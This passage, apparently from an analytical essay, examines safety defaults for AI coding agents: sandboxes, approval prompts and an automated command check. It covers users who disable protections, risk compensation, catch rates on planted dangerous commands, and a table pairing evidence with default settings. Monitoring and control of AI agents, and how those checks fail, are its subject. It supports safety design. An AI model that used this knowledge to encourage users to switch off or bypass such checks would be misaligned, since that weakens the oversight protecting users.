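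However, administrators may know little about individual employees. Garner Health made the automated check the default for all 550 employees, across every function, and a single setting will suit some jobs better than others. Teams can leave less to personal habit by agreeing on which actions need approval, as Wu and colleagues recommend.

### When a safer default backfires

A strict default doesn't protect users who turn it off. Trębacz and colleagues argue that constant approval requests push users to grant full access, or to adopt rules so broad that they amount to the same thing. Inside OpenAI, a sizable minority of users had let every command starting with "python" run outside the sandbox.

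Suppose a strict default reduces harm from 6 to 4 per 1,000 sessions among users who keep it, but the rate is 12 among users who turn off all protection. Average harm will rise above 6 if more than 25% of sessions run without protection. That share is realistic, since 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with prompts off even before the default changed. The developer should therefore count the users who turn off a default as well as the failures among those who keep it.

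Safer defaults could also lead people to take more risks, as better cars did for some drivers. The planted-command test gives a rough idea of how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. Testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the check let through 116, so users relying on the check would have to expose themselves to nearly eight times as many before more got through. Compared with a supervisor who catches 80% of dangerous commands, less than twice as many would be enough.

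Anthropic reports that, among its team and enterprise customers, people who use the check complete about 25% more code changes. That is far from eight times as many. But those people chose to use the check, and the number of changes doesn't show whether they took on more dangerous work. Users who think a safeguard is perfect have the most reason to take extra risks, so it helps that Claude Code's documentation says the check "does not guarantee safety".

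### Matching the default to the evidence

The users who grant agents the most autonomy can be worse than others at detecting errors (adverse selection) but better able to absorb the losses (advantageous selection), so a developer may need to combine rows of the table below. Advantageous selection is also less reassuring than it seems, because capable users' low incident rate may not hold for everyone else.

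| What the evidence shows | What to make the default | Who can have more autonomy | What would justify changing the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy delegators miss more failures | A sandbox and an automated check, with prompts only for costly or irreversible actions | Users who catch planted commands during ordinary work | Heavy delegators catch as many planted commands as other users |
| Heavy delegators are less able to absorb losses | Backups the agent can't reach, and low spending limits | Users who have restored a file recently and could afford the largest likely loss | Heavy delegators recover from failures as well as other users |
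| Heavy delegators are more capable or better protected | Backups and an automated check, with unchecked autonomy left as an option | Anyone who chooses it, with limits on irreversible actions | A randomized trial finds no extra harm among people who wouldn't have chosen more autonomy |
| The direction is unknown | Backups, a sandbox, an automated check and spending limits, which help whoever delegates most | Anyone, inside the sandbox | A staggered, randomized rollout that measures autonomy, detection and losses in the same users |
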